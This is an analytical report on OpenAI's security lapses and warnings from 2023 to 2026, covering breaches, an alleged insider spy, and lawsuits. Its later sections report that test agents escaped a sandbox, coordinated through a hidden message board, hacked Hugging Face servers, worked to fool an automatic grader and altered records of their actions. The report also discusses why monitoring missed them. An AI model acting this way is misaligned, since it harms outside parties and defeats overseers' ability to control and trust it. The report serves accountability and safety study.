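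His lawyer, David Rizk, relies on this gap. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan over the recorder, but not with stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence, in a request for his release, argued that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence for either theory. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete. About a week after the defence's request, they said the recordings may contain trade secrets. That would make the material valuable, but it would not show that he meant to pass it on.

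On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail after finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. Tse was concerned about the Saudi government's offer to pay a "possibly limitless" part of the bail, and about the one-way plane tickets it had bought for Alfozan's wife and child. On 24 November, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Between them, Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report that Alfozan was to pay half of the bond, three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, and he was to wear an ankle monitor.

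In the 25 November motion, prosecutors ask a federal judge to reverse that decision. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the hearing was scheduled for 3 December. The dispute is about whether Alfozan would flee, and his lawyer says he has complied with every condition of his release. Neither outcome would settle whether he is guilty or whom he was recording for.

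### A phishing attempt that failed

If its own account is right, OpenAI has stopped at least one hacking attempt that may have come from a foreign power. In October 2024 the company disclosed that a suspected China-based group, which it called SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user earlier that year and emailed staff asking for customer support. The attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data, according to *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024). OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work inboxes.

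This counts against the broadest version of the employees' warning, because at least one defence worked against an attacker of the kind they feared, before the rush of security measures in 2026. The attempt also shows that the danger was real, though not that the Chinese state was behind the attempt. China's government denies that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks.

The evidence comes from OpenAI alone, and it would not include any break-in the company failed to notice. Blocking a malicious attachment is also a fairly routine job in corporate security. The filter that stopped SweetSpecter would not have stopped Hacktron two years later, because Hacktron's route involved no email to an employee.

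### The criticisms and the events compared

| Criticism | Event | What the event shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most code was in one monorepo | Hacktron's break-in, July 2026 | An outsider could reach the monorepo through one employee's account | That anyone copied code, or could have reached the separate repositories or the model weights |
| Research documents were on GitHub and Slack | Flaws that researchers described to The New York Times, September 2026 | By their account, outsiders viewed staff messages | That the messages contained research secrets |
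| Employees could find information unrelated to their work | The Alfozan case, October 2026 | If the allegations are true, an engineer could look up executives' Saudi meetings with an internal AI tool | That he is guilty, that he took code, or that Saudi Arabia received anything |
| Testing tools changed without regular security reviews | The Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Flaws in an internal service could let agents out of a test environment | That a review would have found those flaws |
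| Foreign governments could get information with relative ease | The phishing attempt of 2024 | By OpenAI's account, its controls stopped one China-linked group | That they would have stopped an attack that did not rely on email |

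## Which warnings from 2023 to 2025 are on the record?

Two named former OpenAI employees have given warnings similar to those in the Reuters story. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo in 2023 about foreign states stealing OpenAI's technology and gave it to members of the board. William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that hundreds of engineers could at times have stolen the company's best models. OpenAI has also confirmed the break-in of early 2023. This evidence makes it much more likely that Reuters' sources were describing real complaints, but it does not confirm that anyone complained about security before ChatGPT's launch.

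### The break-in of early 2023

A hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and read an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco office in April 2023, according to two unnamed people cited in The Star. The executives did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

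It is less certain when the board heard. In a statement in Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024), OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the board was told before Aschenbrenner joined, but gave no exact date. He was an early member of the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. So the directors probably knew by that summer, and may have heard in April along with the staff. Bourgeois also confirmed on the record a break-in that only anonymous sources had described until then.

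The two people said the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. That reason fits American law fairly well, since breach-notification laws mostly cover stolen personal data, and a private company that loses only its own research usually has no duty to announce it. Publicity might also have shown other hackers that the forum was worth attacking.

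The executives' belief that the hacker had no foreign backing is a weaker reason for not calling the FBI, because the FBI investigates the theft of trade secrets as well as spying.

The hacker did not reach the systems that hold OpenAI's AI, and the break-in did not reveal the code behind those systems, according to a photo caption in The Star. Neither The Star nor Cyber Daily reports how the hacker got in, how long the intrusion lasted or which discussions the hacker read. The "details about the design" of OpenAI's technology could be a passing remark about an experiment or a full explanation of how the company trained GPT-4, which it released that March.

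The news worried some employees more than it worried the executives. They feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger national security, and there were questions about how seriously OpenAI was treating the problem. These worries closely resemble the ones Reuters reported and date from about five months after ChatGPT came out.

### A memo about foreign spies

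In 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him, Aschenbrenner described his memo in detail in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written in 2023 that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he gave it to a couple of board members. The Star reports that the memo named the Chinese government among the likely thieves.

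By his account, leaders made it clear within days that they were very unhappy he had gone to the board, and he received a formal warning. Colleagues and managers had responded favorably to the same memo before the board saw it. If his account is right, the leaders objected more to his sharing the memo with the board than to what it said.

He also told Patel, "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security." This is secondhand, and he didn't name the directors or say what changes they wanted. But it suggests that at least once, an employee's warning reached the board and directors pressed management about it. It doesn't show whether management then did what the directors asked.

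Aschenbrenner was applying a very high standard when he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". He expected AI that could automate AI research within a few years, and he discussed the coming race with China in terms of the Manhattan Project. He told Patel that startups "aren't fit to handle WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). According to The Star, he thought OpenAI's security could not protect its key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company. Few companies of OpenAI's size could have met that standard, and OpenAI might have fallen far short of it even with decent security for a young software firm in 2023.

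Whether he was right to apply such a standard depended on who wanted the technology and what they could do with it. A month before The New York Times reported the break-in, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal networks. If Microsoft could not keep such hackers out, a much smaller company would have struggled. But Chinese companies were also building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, which reduced what a spy could gain. The Star also cites studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI not significantly more dangerous than search engines, though the Hugging Face attack has since made that comparison less convincing.

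Bourgeois disputed Aschenbrenner's description of OpenAI's security, but she did not call any specific claim false or name a safeguard that would have stopped a foreign spy. She also did not deny that he wrote the memo or that directors received it.

Bourgeois's reply is also hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's order of events. By his account, the incident that led him to go to the board happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already at OpenAI. She was referring to a break-in that the company had dealt with before he arrived. Either they meant different incidents or one of them had the order wrong.

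The New York Times seems to have assumed a single incident, since it reported that Aschenbrenner had alluded to the early 2023 break-in on a podcast. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote doesn't identify the item or the incident, so it doesn't establish whether he meant the break-in.

Two separate incidents seem more likely, because an employee is unlikely to confuse something that happened before he joined with the event that made him go over his managers' heads. If so, OpenAI had a second serious security problem, probably in the second half of 2023, which neither he nor Bourgeois described. Her assurance that the company had dealt with the first one would not apply to it.

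### Hundreds of engineers and GPT-4

William Saunders testified that OpenAI's own engineers could have stolen its models, which the hacker of 2023 did not reach. He had resigned after three years on the company's technical staff, and he spoke to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said there had been "long periods of time" when weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4". He added that OpenAI claimed in public to take security seriously but had not made its internal security a priority.

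In the monorepo complaint, Reuters' sources objected to what employees could read with the permissions OpenAI had given them. Saunders instead said that an engineer could get around existing controls and steal the models by copying their weights.

His testimony bears on OpenAI's answer to Reuters that the weights are not in the monorepo. Storing them elsewhere helps only if the controls there work, and by his account those controls had failed for long periods before he left. His account predates the controls of 2026, which may be far better.

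The risk depends heavily on the number of engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can copy a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of stealing it or of losing control of their account to someone who will. With ten such people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 1 per cent. With 300 it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quotes Saunders without his mention of the other engineers, so the problem looks like one researcher's unusual access.

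Saunders's claim carries more weight than a similar one from an unnamed source because he made it under his own name to a Senate committee, where knowingly making a false statement can be a crime. But the claim takes up only two sentences of a statement mostly about the safety of future AI and the need for regulation. He did not identify the weaknesses, say when they existed, or explain how he knew that hundreds of people could have used them. He also did not allege that anyone had stolen a model.

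He also did not say that he or anyone else had reported the weaknesses to OpenAI's leaders. His testimony is good evidence that the company had a serious problem, but much weaker evidence that managers knew of it and chose not to fix it. He described the weaknesses as past, so OpenAI may have found and fixed at least some of them while he was there.

Saunders expected OpenAI to say it was improving, but he said he and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time. He attached an open letter from that year in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board. The request suggests they did not think existing channels were safe, which may partly explain why so few warnings from these years have a name and a date.

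### The years before ChatGPT

No named witness or published document has confirmed the Reuters claim that employees raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Saunders comes closest. He had left OpenAI by September 2024 after three years there, so he must have started by about September 2021, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The weaknesses he described could therefore have existed in the period that Reuters' sources were talking about. But flaws that first appeared in 2023 would fit his words equally well, and even earlier flaws would not show that employees had warned anyone about them.

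Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't a neutral witness, but Helen Toner has made much the same complaint. If they are right, directors had little chance to ask management about security before ChatGPT went public. An employee could still have gone to them directly, but neither woman's account shows whether anyone did.

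The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for a profile that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that she found "a misalignment" between what the company espoused in public and how it operated in private. Her finding resembles Saunders's remark about OpenAI's public claims on security, but it concerned the company's conduct in general, so it is not good evidence of weak access controls.

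Written records from inside the company would be better evidence. Some exist, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Dario Amodei, who left at the end of 2020 and later founded Anthropic. Anything Amodei wrote as an employee therefore dates from well before ChatGPT. However, Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes the memos as a collection of alleged deceptions and manipulations, and does not mention security. A passage in such a memo about who could open which files would support the Reuters claim more strongly than another anonymous source, because it would have been written at the time, without hindsight.

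The claim could be true even though it is unconfirmed. OpenAI was a fairly small research company in 2021, few reporters were covering its internal arguments, and an engineer who thought the code was too open would probably have complained in a chat message or a meeting. According to Matt Knight, OpenAI was already investing in security by then, so it would be surprising if nobody there had argued about it. But complaints from a few engineers would be much less serious than a warning to the board, and there isn't enough evidence from these years to distinguish between the two.

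### How the named warnings compare with the Reuters account

| Account | Audience | Date | Weakness alleged | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' five unnamed sources | Top leaders and the board, without names | Concerns began before November 2022; no date for telling the board | Employees could see too much, and outsiders could get sensitive information with relative ease | Some employees concluded that keeping pace with rivals mattered more to management |
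| Aschenbrenner's memo | A few colleagues and a couple of leaders, later a couple of directors | 2023 | Foreign actors could steal weights and research secrets | By his account, directors pressed management, and leaders were unhappy with him |
| Saunders's testimony | US senators | September 2024, about his three years at OpenAI | Hundreds of engineers could get past access controls and steal GPT-4 | He described none from management |

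Aschenbrenner's memo matches the Reuters account most closely. It went to both audiences that Reuters named and dealt with the same threat from foreign governments. His view of management was also similar. He told Patel that executives had said security was their top priority, but that it invariably lost out when it required serious resources or trade-offs. In that passage he described what executives failed to do, without mentioning Google or Anthropic. Reuters' sources also reported why some employees thought the executives had failed.

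AsiaOne's version of the Reuters story refers to "years of employee complaints to leadership". One memo in 2023 and testimony in 2024 from Saunders, a former employee, fit that description but can't establish a pattern lasting years. The next warnings known to exist in writing are the two employees' emails that The New York Times described in 2026.

The named and unnamed accounts may also overlap, since some of Reuters' five sources could have signed the same letter, read the same memo or spoken publicly before. If so, the accounts would agree partly because they draw on the same people or documents. Saunders's point about GPT-4 is the least likely to be a repetition, because it concerns the models rather than code or documents.

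The named accounts are more informative about the company's response than Reuters's reporting because they include a case where someone escalated a warning. But only Aschenbrenner has described that case in detail, and he did so after losing his job.

On 2 July 2024, the same week that the 2023 break-in became public, an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out on X that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations as plain text, which a hacker with access to the computer could easily read. OpenAI had changed the app to encrypt them by 5 July, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). This flaw was much simpler to address than Aschenbrenner's warning, because anyone could check it and fixing it did not slow down research. Aschenbrenner wanted protection against foreign intelligence services, which would have cost far more and had no obvious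 end point.

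## What did employees warn of before the agent attacks of July 2026?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time, according to the New York Times article of 29 September 2026 that Business Standard reprinted. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

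In their emails, the employees identified a real weakness, which OpenAI has since acknowledged. No reporting on the emails suggests that the employees predicted an attack on another company. Better monitoring would probably have given OpenAI time to prevent the attack, but only if someone had been willing to stop the tests when an alarm came in.

### The emails and the answer

The reporters, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, saw messages in which the employees described their worries, so this warning is better documented than most in the Reuters story.

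Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The reporters attribute the employees' concerns directly to the messages. They describe an exchange, so the executives probably replied in writing too, though the article is less explicit about that. Only the two employees say that nothing changed afterwards. They spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss sensitive matters, and they may not have known about a protection that another team added.

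Executives understood the employees' request and turned it down, replying that the release date came first. This is more damaging than the reporters' phrase "were ignored" suggests, because an executive who never opened the email could plead ignorance. However, the executives may have thought the existing monitoring was good enough and mentioned the schedule only because it was the quickest answer.

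The article does not name the executives. Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey took part in daily security decisions, but that doesn't show that either man wrote the reply.

It's also unclear exactly what the employees wanted. The reporters wrote that the tests were meant "to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models". Securing a model could mean protecting its weights from theft, a concern the emails would share with Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies, or keeping the model itself from getting out, which is closer to what went wrong in July. The complaint about monitoring during tests fits the second meaning better.

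OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company has dedicated channels for raising safety concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its security work faster, according to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026). The two employees already had a way to reach top executives, and their complaint was about the reply they got.

### The attack on Hugging Face

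The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages in total, and found that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it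 into accepting those answers. Part of that effort went into altering the records of what they had done.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### The signs OpenAI missed

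The chronology in OpenAI's report starts in April, when agents first left a file where they had no reason to leave one. By mid-May, agents were exchanging notes on what OpenAI calls a message board. OpenAI discovered much of this only when it reconstructed events afterwards, but people or monitoring tools detected something on several occasions before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
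|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
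| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests the same day |

The message board is the clearest case of information not reaching leaders. Two groups of staff had seen it by the end of June, but the leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of its existence or significance. They treated the compromise as a break-in to repair, and agents soon built a new message board.

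OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but says it is judging with hindsight. That caveat matters most for 27 June. The test was meant to show whether agents could attack software, so responders would have expected some hostile-looking traffic and would have found it harder to tell that the agents had gone beyond their assignment. By 5 July they had less excuse, because they had found an unauthorised user account and administrator-level changes to a service that the agents were supposed to use only for fetching software.

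These missed signs are different from the emails. On 27 June, as far as the report shows, no manager overruled a worried employee. On-call staff looked at an alert and misjudged it. In May, a team saw something, and the report doesn't mention whether it told anyone. Better training and clearer rules about whom to notify could fix such failures. But the two employees did get their concern to people with the power to act, and those people declined, which a better system for passing warnings upward would not have prevented.

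There could still be a connection, because staff who know that executives want tests finished quickly may hesitate to stop one. But there is no evidence that the people on call in June had a release date in mind or knew about the emails. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the emails, but it concentrates on technical lessons and came out a month before the Times article, so the omission is little evidence of how the company regards them.

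### Did the emails foresee the attack?

The employees warned that OpenAI couldn't properly see what its models were doing in tests. This warning about a missing safeguard would have applied equally to a model that quietly cheated on an exam, leaked a password or deleted someone's work. In the published account, the employees did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate or that they would attack an outside company. Such a prediction would have been surprising, because OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

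The dates also leave it unclear whether the employees were reporting an actual escape. The Times dates the emails only to "months before" the agents went rogue. The earliest internet access through the internal service that OpenAI has confirmed was on 26 May, less than seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the employees wrote before 26 May, they would have been warning that OpenAI might fail to notice an escape, not reporting that one.

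They were right on that narrower point. OpenAI had long used automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. But the company admits that this monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research work, which includes training and testing. Forlini likewise concludes from the report that the monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

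The emails may not have been about the research prototype that did most of the hacking. Executives justified the pace by release dates, but OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so the deadline in their reply may have had nothing to do with its tests in July. The only other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial and played a smaller part. Improving monitoring only for models due for release would have left the prototype, the more dangerous of the two, unmonitored. Monitoring the whole test environment would have covered both.

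Brockman offered a different explanation at a roundtable for journalists in New York, in the week OpenAI disclosed the attack. He called it "indicative of just the moment that we're in", according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). He suggested that models are now capable in so many areas that people can lose track of how good they are in any one. He added that the attack showed how good OpenAI's models are at cybersecurity. He spoke two months before the emails became public, so he was not responding to them.

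Brockman's account is only partly convincing as an explanation of the attack. OpenAI was keeping track of its models' hacking skills, since it was running a test to measure them and had switched off some safeguards to see their full extent. But it had failed to follow how the agents were using those skills. The account is more convincing about the agents' cooperation, which OpenAI had seen in training but did not expect in this form.

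### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI has supplied the strongest evidence that better monitoring would have helped. It estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. No one at OpenAI had yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. An equally quick response to an alert on 9 or 10 July would have shut down the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

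But OpenAI's estimate assumes a monitoring system that it expanded after the attack, when it knew what to look for. If the executives had approved a system in the spring, it might not have looked for agents that left one another notes. However, OpenAI also found that the models were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about trying to fool the automatic graders, so a monitor that read what they wrote during testing would have had a good chance of finding this misconduct.

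The larger problem is that staff might not have acted on an alert. They received one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. On 5 July they had evidence of a serious compromise and paused only briefly. Even with the monitoring employees wanted, the attack could still have happened if the same staff had made the same judgements. More detailed monitoring might have changed those judgements by showing that the agents intended to get around their restrictions. A model's written reasoning can show the reason for unusual traffic that a network alert only detects.

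When OpenAI later reviewed the training runs behind the research prototype, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers had increased as training went on. In some cases training rewarded this behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. If earlier monitoring had caught this in May, OpenAI could also have corrected the training or kept the prototype out of cybersecurity tests.

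The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the decisions in early July in *What Happened*. He argues that repairing the server was never going to be enough, because OpenAI went on training the models that had learned to use the message board, and those models then built another one. OpenAI's report supports part of this, since the agents that started the second message board had trained while the first was in use.

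Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project and has long criticised the company, blamed both poor security and careless training that left the models inclined to behave dangerously, according to Yang. He thought other AI companies were not much better. As far as the Times describes them, the two employees' emails dealt with the security problem. Monitoring would have helped with the training problem only if OpenAI had been prepared to act on what it found, perhaps by delaying a model, and the executives had just told the employees that they wanted to avoid delays.

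Acting on the emails would therefore have improved OpenAI's chances considerably, though it would not have guaranteed success. How much it would have helped depends on details that are not public, especially whether the employees asked for more people to watch the tests, for automated monitors, or for the power to stop a test that went wrong. The power to stop a test would have addressed the failure of 27 June most directly.

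### California's case that the attack was foreseeable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and argues that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that threatens the community at large. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

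California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave unpredictably and deceptively to finish a task. He alleges that it nevertheless removed safeguards for its experiments and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, he says, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He attributes this to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

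This argument requires only that OpenAI should have expected harm of roughly this kind, not that anyone predicted an attack on Hugging Face. A company that tests agents' hacking skills with safeguards removed has reason to expect an escape attempt by some route, and OpenAI built a sealed environment because it did expect one. OpenAI's strongest counterargument is that the agents used previously unknown flaws and cooperated in a way nobody had seen before, but this concerns only the route they took.

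Bonta adds that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This could be strong evidence, depending on the dates, which the complaint does not give where it introduces the number. Losses of control before 11 July would show that OpenAI had reason to expect another. Later ones would show that the problem persisted, though some may have been found only because the company started looking harder.

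The complaint's opening paragraphs base the case on OpenAI's knowledge and the missed signs, but do not use the two employees' emails. They quote current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That warning is about where AI development as a whole may lead, so it is much less useful for showing what OpenAI's executives knew about their tests in the spring of 2026.

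The emails would fill that gap. Evidence that employees had pointed out the relevant weakness and that executives had replied would greatly help to show that the company should have foreseen the danger. On the day the Times article appeared, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) that the headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over harm from the agents. He compared it to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerous fuel tank. A court would want the emails rather than the headline. If they concerned a different model, or if the executives had explained why they thought the monitoring was adequate, the comparison with Ford would look much weaker.

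Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. His first point has some merit, because Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. This answers the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless better than the charge that the danger was foreseeable. If several companies' models broke out of tests, the risk came from a common practice rather than one unlikely combination of events. However, those disclosures came after July, so they don't show that OpenAI knew about the other companies' incidents when it ran its own tests.

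### The records that states have demanded

A group of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Sam Altman in early August 2026. They directed OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). An email from the spring about poor monitoring of the tests that led to the attack clearly relates to the intrusion, even if it does not mention Hugging Face, and OpenAI would take a large legal risk by deleting it.

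Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena on 24 August as part of an investigation into what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). "Complete" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts in June and July.

California had also issued subpoenas before it sued, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. By his account, the company had handed over some publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. The two employees' emails with executives were internal, so if his account is accurate, OpenAI had not given them to California by the time the state sued. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would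 continue to do so.

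## What did management do to strengthen security?

OpenAI's management made its largest known security changes after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Two employees had complained about poor monitoring months earlier. Management's steps before the attack, including a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report security flaws) in 2023 and a board committee in 2024, were smaller or are harder to check. Most of the evidence for all these measures comes from OpenAI itself.

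| Date | Measure | Timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | Investment in security | Before ChatGPT | OpenAI's word |
| April 2023 | First bug bounty | Before the 2023 break-in became public | Public programme |
| May and June 2024 | Safety and Security Committee; Paul Nakasone joins the board | Weeks before the 2023 break-in became public | Public appointments |
| March 2025 | Top bounty rises from $20,000 to $100,000 | After the break-in became public | Public programme |
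| 2025 | Tighter internal access | After the break-in became public | Press reports |
| 2025 | Dismissals from the insider-risk team | After the break-in became public | Press report, which OpenAI confirmed |
| July and August 2026 | Isolation, monitoring and training pauses | After the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's word |
| July and August 2026 | CrowdStrike checks OpenAI's findings about the attack | After the Hugging Face attack | Outside check, as OpenAI describes it |
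| August 2026 | A quarter of certain engineers work on security | After the Hugging Face attack | One unnamed source, and a similar figure from OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Sprint with Cathedral, higher bounties, tests by Hacktron | After the attack and the discovery of the recorder | OpenAI's word |

### Evidence from before ChatGPT

In 2024, Matt Knight said OpenAI had invested in security "years before ChatGPT." The Star reported his statement without a budget, staff number or example, so the remark does not show whether the company had hired one security engineer or built a whole department.

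The measures with public dates start later. OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. That was five months after ChatGPT came out, and the same month executives told staff about the break-in. The date doesn't refute Knight, because companies usually build a security team before launching a bounty so that somebody can read and act on the reports, and OpenAI probably had one by then.

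Old budgets, hiring dates or an early audit would show how much OpenAI invested in security. Releasing them now would carry little risk, because the company has changed so much since 2022.

### Oversight and bounties in 2024 and 2025

The Star reported that OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee to explore how to handle the risks of future technologies. Nakasone joined both the committee and the board. OpenAI set up the committee and appointed him shortly before the 2023 break-in became public, so bad publicity about the break-in can't have prompted either step. However, the directors had known about the break-in for about a year.

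Nakasone's experience against foreign spies fits the warning in Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo well. But the committee's first members included Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own work. After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the company's review. That doesn't show whether the committee had looked at the test environments before the attack.

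There is little evidence that OpenAI tightened internal access. In July 2024 The Star described OpenAI and Anthropic as already locking down their technical operations, but gave no details. Press reports in 2025 described tighter access at OpenAI. These reports may help date the restrictions OpenAI later mentioned to Reuters. Any changes the company made did not stop Hacktron in July 2026.

OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty fivefold to $100,000 on 26 March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). It also invited research proposals on subjects such as software patching and the security of AI agents. The company wrote in *Security on the path to AGI* that it was expanding its security programme and looking for engineers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six further protections for advanced AI, but the proposal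 isn't evidence that anyone had implemented them.

By the end of 2025 management knew that its models were becoming much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, rose from 27 per cent for a model tested in August to 76 per cent for one tested in November. The company wrote that it was investing in safeguards and expected the trend to continue. Seven months later, its monitoring still did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools.

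### The insider-risk team

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-threat team, which worked to keep model weights and other confidential details from reaching outsiders. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* reports the dismissals, citing The Information. OpenAI confirmed them and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew.

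That could well be true. Catching a careless employee who copies files to a home computer takes different skills from catching a recruit of a foreign intelligence service, and a growing company may need to replace people who can only do the former. But OpenAI could explain a budget cut the same way. Comparing the number of people who left with the number hired to replace them would show which it was. The dismissals also came in a year when the US government was taking theft more seriously. In early 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had introduced rules requiring a licence to transfer the weights of advanced models to users in other countries.

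OpenAI had at least one working defence against insiders by the autumn of 2026. Its technical surveillance countermeasures team, which searches rooms for listening devices, found the hidden recorder during a routine sweep on 30 September, according to Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*. Cross also writes that OpenAI's own AI models found the device, but the article's more detailed account says the models analysed the device's data after the sweep. Finding the recorder in a routine sweep is better evidence of a working programme than finding it after a tip-off would be. Still, prosecutors allege dozens of recordings, which suggests that the sweeps did not catch the suspect quickly.

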